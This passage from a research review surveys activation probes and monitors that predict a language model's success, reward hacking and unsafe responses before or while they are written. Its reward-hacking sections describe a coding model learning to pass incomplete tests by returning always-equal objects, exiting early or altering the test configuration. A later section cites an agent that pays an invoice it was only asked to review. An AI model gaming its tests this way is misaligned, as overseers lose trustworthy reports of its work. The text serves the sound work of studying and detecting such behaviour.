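where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor that they set just below 1. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. If a probe predicts 0.6 after one token and 0.3 after the next, the error is about −0.3, and training pulls the two estimates together unless the activations explain the change.

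Xu and colleagues avoided training every estimate directly on the final reward because a probe could then rely on fixed properties of the question, such as its difficulty, and ignore the reasoning. But their loss does not clearly prevent this. If the model solves a problem with probability p and γ = 1, a probe that outputs p at every token makes no errors until the end, where its expected squared error is p(1 − p). A probe that outputs the exact value at every token makes many small errors along the way, but their expected squares also add up to p(1 − p), because successive changes in the exact value are uncorrelated. Minimising the loss as written therefore does not favour the probe that follows the reasoning.

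Experiments with full-sized critics also give little support to the temporal-difference approach. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of about 5,000 partial solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems by sampling 20 continuations of each. Predicting the problem's average reward for every partial solution gave a mean error of 0.164. A critic did about as well on problems it had not seen, with a mean error of 0.161 when trained on the final reward and 0.169 when its targets relied mostly on its own later estimates. In both cases, its estimates stayed close to the problem's average reward. A method that fits no probe did better. It estimates a state's value by averaging the final rewards of other sampled responses, giving more weight to those with similar activations, and so requires many samples for each prompt.

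Xu and colleagues ran their main test at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any reasoning. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value probe's average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe and 0.62 for question length alone. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length beat the value probe on both benchmarks. The comparison also favours the value probe, because its scores come from whichever number of inputs worked best. At the end of the response, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8, which fits POISE's finding that activations from an attempt are more informative than those from the prompt.

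Xu and colleagues removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights and found that the probe remained accurate with less than 1% of the activation's coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons". To test whether the model depends on them, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they removed the same number of random coordinates. In layer 2, removing the top 1% cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four points.

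The model's reasoning clearly depends on these coordinates, but they may do something other than estimate its own success. Reasoning answers are also longer than factual ones, so small disruptions have more chances to accumulate. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and add that a probe trained on different samples might select other coordinates, and that the selected ones may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values. However, they tested several known kinds of influential coordinates in layer 2, and removing those lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

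A second probe in the same study predicts changes in value between paragraphs. Its labels come from sampling several continuations at each paragraph break, and training used only changes larger than 0.3. Averaged across layers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the measured changes. Although this signal is weak, repeatedly using the probe from the best layer to choose each next paragraph from four candidates raised average MATH500 accuracy across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

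### Scoring finished answers

Some probes judge a response after the model has written it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built one called SWIFT to pick the best of several answers to the same question. For each token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two weighted sums. One is a reward r_t. The other passes through the function σ to give a gate g_t between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole response is

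R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

SWIFT learns its weights from examples labelled correct or incorrect. Its gates make the final score slightly nonlinear, but it has only 180,000 to 300,000 parameters, while the reward models Guo and colleagues compared it with have around 7 billion or more.

The correctness of a finished solution is easy to predict from the model's activations. In a preliminary test on 3,000 competition mathematics problems, a linear classifier on activations averaged over all tokens identified correct solutions by Llama-3.1-8B with about 80% accuracy at every layer. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, because the model solves roughly half of such problems.

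Guo and colleagues then trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems with eight responses each and used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 new responses. Across three models, the chosen answers to competition mathematics problems were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for a single response and 52.9% for answers chosen by the best of six existing reward models. When they fine-tuned one of those reward models on the same responses as SWIFT, it reached 51.1%. On school mathematics, the gap between SWIFT and the fine-tuned model was much smaller, at 89.0% versus 88.4%.

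SWIFT estimates s(x, y), the score of one particular response, rather than V(x), so the model must write the response first. All the candidates answer the same question, so recognising an easy question doesn't help SWIFT choose between them. Averaging its scores over many responses would give an estimate of V(x), but this would require generating the samples that a propensity probe is supposed to avoid. SWIFT also needs separate training for each model.

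### Reward hacking: detecting the adapter or the behaviour

In all these studies, a high reward meant that the model had done the task, but a model that hacks its reward can get a high reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to interfere with the tests. A probe for expected reward would then give a high score to the behaviour that a safety team wants to catch, so a probe for detecting reward hacking needs to be trained on a different label.

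In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) took their labels from how they had trained the model. They fine-tuned adapters, small sets of extra weights, for Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a control adapter only on ordinary instructions and answers, and a "hack" adapter only on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit the scoring method. They trained four more adapters on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

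Their monitor passes the activations from each of the last four layers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. It standardises these features, compresses them to their main directions of variation and applies logistic regression. It then averages the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

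Wilhelm and colleagues trained the whole pipeline on the control adapter and the full hack adapter only. They tested it on all six, with GPT-4o's verdicts on the written answers as the reference. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that really are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags:

| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
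|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

A strength of the test is that both training adapters answered the same prompts, so the monitor could not succeed by recognising topics. But its training labels recorded which adapter was running, not whether a particular response was a hack. The adapters may also differ in tone, length or formatting, and the monitor could have learned any of these differences, a problem known as confounding.

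The mixed adapters are a partial check, because a single adapter can produce both hacks and honest answers. F1 still depends on how common hacks are. If an adapter hacked in 80% of its responses, a monitor that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.89. Wilhelm and colleagues also argue that activations can reveal reward hacking when the written answer looks harmless. Such cases count as false alarms under GPT-4o's labels, and the study has no independent evidence to show whether the monitor or the labels are correct.

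The average score rose with the share of hacking examples for Falcon and Llama but levelled off for Qwen. When the models reasoned step by step, Llama's scores peaked early in the response and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that stops a response after the first few hundred tokens might therefore work well for one model but miss much of the signal in another.

### What a model learns before it starts hacking

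In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model while it learned to hack. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems and based its reward on an incomplete set of tests. The model could pass these tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program early, or changing the test configuration. A second, complete set of tests checked whether the program worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the first set and less than 0.1 on the second.

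At first, the model's pass rates rose on both the complete and the incomplete tests. The rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12 as the rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

Beigi and colleagues propose that the model acquires an ability, which they call PRIME, before it begins to hack regularly. They measure three components of it separately:

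- correctness assessment: whether the model can judge if a solution does the intended task
- proxy recognition: whether it can predict if the incomplete tests would accept the solution
- exploit reasoning: whether it can identify how a solution could pass those tests without doing the task

At each stage of training, they showed the model the same problems and solutions, asked it about each component, and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers from 0 to 5. They call these questions "direct probes", but the questions don't involve activations.

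The activation probes use the vector at the last token of each question, before the model answers. For each component, the probe's direction is the average vector for questions whose answers were graded 4 or 5 minus the average for those whose answers were graded 0 or 1. A new activation's score is its projection onto that direction.

| Component | Emerges in answers | Emerges in activations | AUROC | AUROC on a new type of exploit |
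|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | Step 27 | Step 22 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 47 | Step 43 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 103 | Step 96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began only around step 164. The activation scores rose well before that, but they would not have provided a warning in this run because Beigi and colleagues computed the directions from the model at step 200 and applied them to earlier stages. To use such scores as a warning, a developer would need directions from a previous run and evidence that they still worked in the new one.

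The AUROC figures are also for a narrower task than predicting whether the model would submit a hack itself. The probe uses the model's activations while the model considers a solution that someone else supplied, and predicts how graders will rate the model's comments on that solution.

Beigi and colleagues forecast future hacking by asking the model about known hacks and measuring how often it showed all three components. When the current hack rate was below 5%, the rate 20 training steps later averaged 37% if this measure was high and 5% if it was low. The measure therefore added information beyond the model's current behaviour.

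But the PRIME measure does not track the current rate of hacking. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests at step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the measure stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the incomplete tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had kept the ability to hack but mostly stopped using it. That may be useful for a developer to know, but treating 0.73 as a propensity would greatly overestimate how often the model was hacking.

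Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This is some evidence that the directions influence behaviour. However, the intervention also reduced the number of partial solutions that passed the incomplete tests without hacking, and ordinary failures became more common. Beigi and colleagues therefore do not present it as a clean way to prevent hacking.

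Neither reward-hacking study trained a probe to predict how often a model hacks a given problem. A researcher could do this by sampling many solutions to each problem, running both sets of tests on them, and using the share of hacks as the label. This would test a propensity probe on real misbehaviour with automatically generated labels, and hacking rates late in training would be high enough to measure with few samples.

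### From task reward to harm scores

The same leave-one-out target works for predicting harm. The probe reads one response and predicts the average harm score of the others, which keeps that response's own score from leaking into the label. Ridge regression is also a sensible starting point, because larger networks added little in POISE.

A program checked every answer in the POISE experiments. The method's accuracy may not carry over to rewards from an AI judge, whose consistent mistakes a probe could learn. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the method works with such rewards.

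The rarity of unsafe responses is a larger obstacle. Suppose a researcher has 4,096 training examples, each labelled with the outcome of one other response. If the model succeeds half the time, about 2,048 labels are positive. If it gives an unsafe response 1% of the time, only about 41 labels are positive, and the probe still has more than 5,000 weights to fit. The researcher could choose prompts that produce more unsafe responses, but would then need to recalibrate the probe's predicted rates before using it on ordinary traffic.

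Token entropy will probably also be less useful for predicting unsafe outputs than for predicting success in mathematics. In mathematics, an uncertain model is more likely to be wrong, so entropy alone predicts success well. But a model can have low entropy whether it refuses a dangerous request or complies with it. Entropy may still help identify prompts where the model is uncertain whether to comply.

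A probe that needs a finished response is also less useful to a safety monitor, because the operator can have a judge score that response directly. The probe then adds only an estimate of what the model would do on other attempts. For decisions made before the model starts to write, the relevant result from the Qwen3-4B experiments is the 0.569 correlation from prompt activations alone, well below the 0.834 from all inputs combined.

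## Probes that predict unsafe responses before they are written

A probe that predicts an unsafe response before the model starts writing can use only the activations from the prompt. Using activations from the first few tokens of the response, or from the model's reasoning, provides more information but leaves less time to intervene. Researchers have tried all of these positions, nearly always labelling each example with the verdict on a single response, so their probes predict one outcome. The F1 and AUROC scores they report do not measure calibration.

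### A harmful request and a model that complies

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, start from the idea that a harmful response requires both a harmful request and a model that complies with it. Their system, SafeSwitch, trains one probe to recognise harmful requests and another to predict compliance, then multiplies their outputs:

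P(unsafe response) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance).

For the phishing email in the earlier example, the probes might output 0.9 and 0.3, whose product is 0.27. They might output 0.99 and 0.01 for the pipe bomb request, and 0.01 and 0.99 for the banana bread recipe. The product is about 0.01 for both, and a propensity estimate should be low in both cases.

Multiplying the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model complies gives the exact probability of a harmful response only if the second probability is conditional on the request being harmful. Suppose that half the requests in a set are harmful, but probes cannot distinguish them from the harmless ones. The model complies with 10% of the harmful requests and all of the harmless ones, so the true rate of harmful responses is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. A compliance probe trained on both kinds of request would output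 0.55, and the product would be 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.275. Training the compliance probe only on harmful requests avoids this error.

Han and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes are small neural networks, not linear probes. With activations from the last few layers at the end of the prompt, two probes combined reached F1 scores above 85%. A single probe trained directly on whether the response was harmful scored at least four points lower.

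Letting the model generate a few tokens first improved the compliance probe, since the opening words of a response often reveal whether it is a refusal. It made the harmful-request probe much worse, because whether a request is harmful depends only on the prompt and the new tokens add noise. Han and colleagues therefore applied the harmful-request probe at the end of the prompt and the compliance probe after three generated tokens. The combined F1 rose above 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and above 87% for three other models.

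These scores partly reflect how well the probes recognise harmless requests. The false alarms that Han and colleagues describe include questions about historical events and violent games, so the test data were not limited to harmful requests. Among harmful requests, the probes were generally less accurate on topics where the model complied more often. The topics with the lowest accuracy included financial advice and the promotion of religion.

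When the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch makes the model more likely to refuse. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate from 58.1% to 6.6%. Applying the same change to every prompt cut the rate to 2.3%, but it also lowered the model's score on harmless requests that sound harmful from 73.5 to 36.5. When the probes decided which prompts to change, that score was 62.5. The threshold is better suited to deciding about one response than to estimating risk. The phishing request would never trigger it, although the model writes the email three times in ten. Two factors of 0.7 wouldn't trigger it either, because their product is 0.49.

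### Recognising harm without refusing

Predicting harmfulness and refusal separately makes most sense if the model also handles them separately. The steering experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* support this separation for a few models, and newer work has examined more models.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared three versions of each of four small models: the base model, the instruction-tuned version, and an "abliterated" version, with weights edited to remove the direction associated with refusal. For each of the twelve models, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, using 100 examples of each. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the abliterated models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of those of the versions that still refuse.

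A model can therefore lose its refusal mechanism while a harm probe goes on ranking requests in much the same order.

Llorente-Saguer also found that the harm direction lay about 73° from the direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. This angle is only limited evidence that the two directions represent separate features, because both come from comparing harmful with harmless requests, and neither uses labels for what the model did. One is computed from the highest value of each activation coordinate across the request's tokens, and the other from the activations at the last token before the response. Each direction also detects harmful requests well when applied to the other's activations, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. As Llorente-Saguer notes, the measurements don't show whether the directions represent two features or one feature captured in two ways.

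*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares harm detection with the changes in activations that accompany refusal in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, by a little under one standard deviation. The changes that accompanied refusal were small in early layers and grew about 37-fold between layers 4 and 18. At every layer, these changes were almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in absolute value. This would explain how the model can detect harm in every tested language and still refuse unevenly across them.

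The separation may not take the same form in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines four models and finds that refusal depends on harmfulness in two of them, with causal evidence for only one. In the third, refusal responds to moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth are unclear. Each model should therefore have its own compliance probe, even if the harm probe seems to transfer between models.

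### Predicting only when confident

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a linear probe to predict properties of the finished response from the prompt alone. The probe's input was the activation at the last token of the prompt, taken from layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their main aim was to save computation. If the probe was confident about the answer the model would reach after reasoning, the system returned that answer at once. Over 27 text classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

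To decide when the probe is confident enough, they borrowed from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to control a classifier's errors. The probe's confidence is the probability it gives to the more likely outcome. On a validation set, Ashok and May looked for the lowest threshold q that satisfies

(correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9.

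Suppose 150 validation predictions have a confidence of at least 0.7, and 132 of them (88%) are correct. At 0.8, 120 predictions remain, and 110 of them (92%) are correct. Only the 0.8 threshold is accurate enough to qualify. When confidence is below the threshold, the system makes no prediction and lets the model write its response.

They applied this method to predict whether the model would answer or refuse. The probe made confident predictions for 83% of cases on WildJailbreak, a mix of malicious and benign prompts. On SelfAware and KnownUnknown, which contain questions that may have no answer, it did so for 44% and 15%. More than 90% of the confident predictions were correct on all three datasets. That accuracy depends on new prompts resembling the validation set, and the method can miss its target accuracy even when they do. When the probe predicted whether the model would follow a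 required JSON format, its accuracy on one dataset was only 84%.

The WildJailbreak result provides little evidence about propensity, because Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests. To the extent that the model obeyed, "will refuse" and "is malicious" were the same label, and a probe for malicious requests would have scored just as well. The malicious prompts that the model answered anyway would be a better test, but many of them may be among the 17% on which the probe made no prediction.

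A confidence threshold also tends to exclude intermediate propensities. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, a perfectly calibrated probe has a confidence of 0.7 that it will refuse, and the system makes no prediction unless the threshold q is below 0.7. This is sensible for a system that must be right about one response, but a safety team would want to see the 30% estimate.

Ashok and May found that the probe did slightly worse when the model's output was longer (a correlation of −0.06). Larger models were easier to predict. The probe did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the necessary knowledge.

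### When every request is harmful

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used only harmful requests. This removed the easiest shortcut, detecting whether a request is harmful, because even a perfect probe for that concept does no better than chance when every request is harmful.

The study covered five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three from the s1.1 series and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). Training on mathematics and science had weakened these models' refusals, and up to 75% of the responses in a dataset were unsafe. The models therefore produced enough safe and unsafe examples, which would be hard to get from a model that refuses nearly everything.

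Chan and colleagues had the model reason about each request for a fixed number of tokens, 500 in the main tests. They split the reasoning into sentences, about 33 on average, and removed them one at a time from the end. After each cut, the model wrote a new final response from the remaining reasoning, and an automatic judge labelled the response safe or unsafe. For s1.1-7B, the 313 requests in StrongReject, one of three benchmarks, yielded 10,263 pairs of partial reasoning and response.

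The probe takes the last-layer activation at the end of the last remaining sentence. Chan and colleagues compressed this activation to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. They tested the probe on requests left out of its training. For comparison, they gave the written reasoning to GPT-4.1-nano, to the benchmarks' own harmfulness classifiers, and to ModernBERT, a text classifier they trained on the same labels.

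The F1 scores in the table use "safe" as the class to detect because safe responses were rarer. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) measures how well a method ranks the responses across all thresholds. Each text column gives the best result from any text method, so the F1 and PR-AUC results may come from different methods.

| Model and benchmark | Probe F1 | Best text F1 | Probe PR-AUC | Best text PR-AUC |
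|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

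The probe had the best F1 in every row, but on the two R1 models it did not have the best PR-AUC, and on s1.1-14B its lead was negligible. F1 depends on the threshold a method uses to separate safe from unsafe. The harmfulness classifiers used thresholds set for a different task, judging whether a text is harmful, while the probe learned its threshold from these labels. On the R1 models, the probe's higher F1 may therefore come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking.

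People also found the task hard. Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 examples, and their average F1 was 0.57 without training examples and 0.52 with them. A probe trained on 100 examples did better than both groups and GPT-4.1 given the same 100 examples. The students reported that a model could call a request illegal in its reasoning and then answer it, or do the reverse.

The evidence that activations beat text is still incomplete. ModernBERT was the only text model that Chan and colleagues fine-tuned on these labels, and its results varied a lot between runs. They also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation system blocked it. The probe may also have used differences between topics, like those Larsen found.

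Chan and colleagues then used only the first part of the reasoning to predict the response that follows the complete reasoning. With s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The starting value is well above the 27 from random guessing in the main test, so the prompt already carries much of the information. In runs with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, probes given 30 to 40 sentences kept an F1 of 50 to 60 even when 50 more sentences followed. Probes given five or fewer fell to between 35 and 40.

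Probes trained to predict the immediate response predicted the eventual response better than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues infer that the model largely settles on its answer early in the reasoning. The amount of training data might also explain the difference, because each look-ahead probe could use only one point in the reasoning per request, while the immediate-response probe learned from all of them.

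Each label in this study records one outcome, since the model wrote a single response after each cut. The labels for one request show how its outcome varies with the length of the reasoning, but estimating V(x) would require several responses from the same point. The results cover only models that had no further safety training after learning to reason.

### From the first generated token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the activations just after a response's first token to predict whether the complete response will be harmful. They chose this point because the first token, or the model's state after producing it, may indicate whether the response will be harmful. In one test, a classifier trained at this position was less accurate when they applied it to activations from the end of the prompt.

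ForeSight begins with a linear classifier at each layer and keeps the activation coordinates with the largest weights. It groups coordinates that rise and fall together, averages each group, and passes the averages from all layers to a small neural network. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average F1 over five benchmarks was 73.1, compared with about 60 for linear probes on a single layer. Before the response is written, information about whether it will be unsafe may therefore be spread over several layers.

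Wang and colleagues also used a single outcome as the target. They generated one response per prompt, had three models judge it, and kept it only if all three agreed. This removed about a quarter of Llama's responses and 13% of Qwen3-8B's. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test leaves out many partial or ambiguous answers. When they examined borderline responses separately, ForeSight's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.34 with the number of judges that voted "harmful".

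Some of the results depend on very few harmful responses. On the HarmEval benchmark, all three judges called 9 of Qwen3-8B's responses harmful and 458 safe. The published scores imply that the test set had 94 responses, only one of them harmful. ForeSight flagged that response and one safe one, which gives the reported F1 of 83.1, averaged over the two classes. If it had missed the harmful response, the score would have been about 50. The Llama results are more informative because that model produced far more harmful responses.

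Wang and colleagues also report false alarms on sensitive prompts that received safe or evasive responses, and suggest that the early activations may overweight the risk in the prompt. In a small trial, they redrew the first token whenever ForeSight's score was high. Of 25 prompts that had received harmful responses, 17 then received safe ones. A second sample from the same model is sometimes safe anyway, so it is hard to know how much ForeSight contributed without a comparison group that redraws tokens at random.

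### Following the reasoning from start to finish

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) apply a probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response will be harmful. They call the resulting series of scores a probe trajectory. The probe is a small neural network that combines several layers. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, labelled the actual responses of seven reasoning models, so this probe also predicts one outcome.

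The score of a probe that used only the latest token was unstable, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Pooling helped a lot. Max pooling keeps the highest value each of the probe's internal features has reached so far, and average pooling keeps a running mean. The table shows the AUROC for different training data, averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Latest token | Average pooling | Max pooling |
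|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset texts inside a question about harmfulness | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Dataset responses alone inside such a question | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Dataset texts as ordinary messages | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its response | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

How well average pooling works seems to depend on details of the method. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that its performance was close to random.

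Only the last row uses labels for what the model itself did. The other rows use labels from existing datasets, which would be the same for any model. With max pooling, the best probe trained on dataset labels averaged an AUROC of 0.940, only 0.020 below the probe trained on the model's own behaviour. Chrabąszcz and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers can skip generating and labelling responses. But it also suggests that much of the AUROC comes from detecting harmful content. The test set includes harmless prompts, which raises the AUROC of a probe that detects such content.

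Harmful responses that follow safe-looking reasoning are a harder test for the probes. The reasoning and the response differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses, the probes caught roughly 40% of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning. They missed most of these cases, but catching some is useful because a monitor that reads the text would have little evidence of harm.

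Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, using features such as its final value, trend and variability. The pooled probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and in those 34 the second classifier raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. It added little where the pooled probe was already accurate. Some of the gain may be achievable by just reversing the pooled probe's scores. On one dataset, reversing them would have raised the AUROC for Gemma-4-12B from 0.307 to 0.693, compared with 0.802 for the trajectory classifier.

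As in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, predictions of harmfulness improved gradually as the probe received more of the reasoning. Predictions of mathematical errors were less accurate overall, but were nearly at their best after the first 5% of the reasoning. A monitor for harmful responses may therefore need more of the reasoning than one for wrong answers.

### Harmful actions by AI agents

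When a model acts as an agent, a harmless request can still lead to an unsafe outcome. *Agent Safety From Within* gives the example of an agent that is asked to review an invoice and pays it instead. The SafeSwitch formula would give this case a score near zero, because its first factor is the probability that the request is harmful.

*Agent Safety From Within* distinguishes unsafe tool use from harmful content, which is visible in the text of a request or action. It compares pairs of recorded interactions that have identical messages and final actions and differ only in that one version omits information from the description of the tool the agent used. Three guard models, separate models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance at telling the unsafe version from the safe one. Yet a direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and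 a direction in the activations of general-purpose models ranked up to 98% correctly. Making the same change to a tool that the agent never used brought the result close to chance, so the direction was not just detecting edited descriptions.

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly orthogonal through most layers. Noisy estimates could produce the same result, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. But when each direction was estimated separately from two halves of its pairs, the two estimates had a cosine of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so the directions were not mostly noise. The direction for one type of harm was also worse at ranking pairs of the other type. A probe trained on harmful text may therefore miss an agent that misuses its tools.

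A single linear probe can still detect both if its training data include both. On six benchmarks, such a probe had an average F1 of 80.7, against 62.3 for the best guard model, although its lead nearly vanished on benchmarks left out of training. This probe reads a complete record of what an agent did, so it predicts neither a future outcome nor a rate, and it may flag an unsafe action, such as a payment, only after it has gone through. To forecast unsafe actions, a researcher would have to end the record before the action and label it with what the agent did next, ideally over many repeated runs.

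### Training on a rate

One recent safety monitor does use a rate as its target, though it is not a probe on a frozen model. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built StreamGuard, a guard model that reads a response as it appears and estimates how harmful the rest is likely to be. For a prompt x and the response so far, y₁ to y_t, the target is

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[harm score of the completed response],

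averaged over possible continuations. This is the value function of a partly written response, with harm in place of reward.

Kavumba and colleagues estimated how harmful a partial response was likely to become by sampling 16 continuations from each chosen point, having a judge score each completed response from 0 to 1, and using the mean as the target. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing harmful yet, but gets a high target if most continuations are harmful. An opening such as "The" gets a low target, even if the response it came from turned out to be harmful. Labelling every token with the final outcome of a harmful response would mark both openings as unsafe.

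StreamGuard did modestly better than a guard model trained to find the point where a response becomes unsafe. Its average F1 on responses was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the other model. It flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence, while the other model flagged 89.9%. In 91% of these responses, the first sentence was already unsafe, so the test left little room for early warning. The tests also used yes-or-no labels, so they don't show whether about 30% of continuations are harmful when StreamGuard predicts 0.3.

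The continuations used for StreamGuard's target came from four models, two Llama and two Qwen, to make the monitor usable with many systems, so the target is not the propensity of any particular model either. A model that refuses more often than these four would be safer than StreamGuard predicts. For a probe on a frozen model, a researcher could sample the continuations from that same model, and the averages would estimate that model's V(x).

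## How much of the prediction comes from the prompt alone

The activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt's tokens and the model's fixed weights. A probe at that position can therefore succeed just by recognising the prompt's topic or wording. On Larsen's data, for example, a probe that detected only copyright requests would have looked fairly accurate.

The usual check is to compare the probe with a text baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels using only the prompt's words. The gap between their scores measures how much the activations help a simple predictor. Any gain comes from the model putting the prompt's information into a form that a weighted sum can use, not from information missing from the prompt, so a better text classifier may close the gap.

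### Ranking prompts and ranking responses

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 5% of the time to one type of prompt and 60% of the time to another. A researcher samples one response to each of 100 prompts of each type and gets 5 + 60 = 65 unsafe responses and 135 safe ones, which make 8,775 pairs of one unsafe and one safe response. A score that depends only on the prompt's type puts 5,700 pairs in the right order and 200 in the wrong order, and it ties on 2,875. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

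(5,700 + 1,437.5) / 8,775 = 0.81.

When a researcher samples many responses to a single prompt, the probe's score is the same for all of them, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within prompts) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between prompts),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt. This share is usually tiny. With 20 responses to each of the 200 prompts, about 11,500 of 3.5 million pairs share a prompt, or 0.3%. Ordering all of those perfectly instead of at random would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. With one response per prompt, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC says nothing about telling apart responses to the same prompt. Most tests of probes for unsafe responses have this design.

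This is a fault if the probe is supposed to pick out which response will be unsafe, for instance so that an operator can stop it, but not if it is supposed to estimate V(x). The task is then to rank prompts by their rates of unsafe responses, which is all a probe at the end of the prompt can do. But a score based on type alone is a crude estimate of V(x). If the 60% is an average over prompts with rates from 20% to 95%, the score misses all of those differences. Comparing prompts within each type would reveal this.

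In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed repeated attempts by software agents at the same tasks. One agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs but 0.5 within each task. In the larger datasets, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared by AUROC were runs of different tasks or by different models. A score based only on task difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945, while monitors given only the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Activation probes were also weak early in a run.

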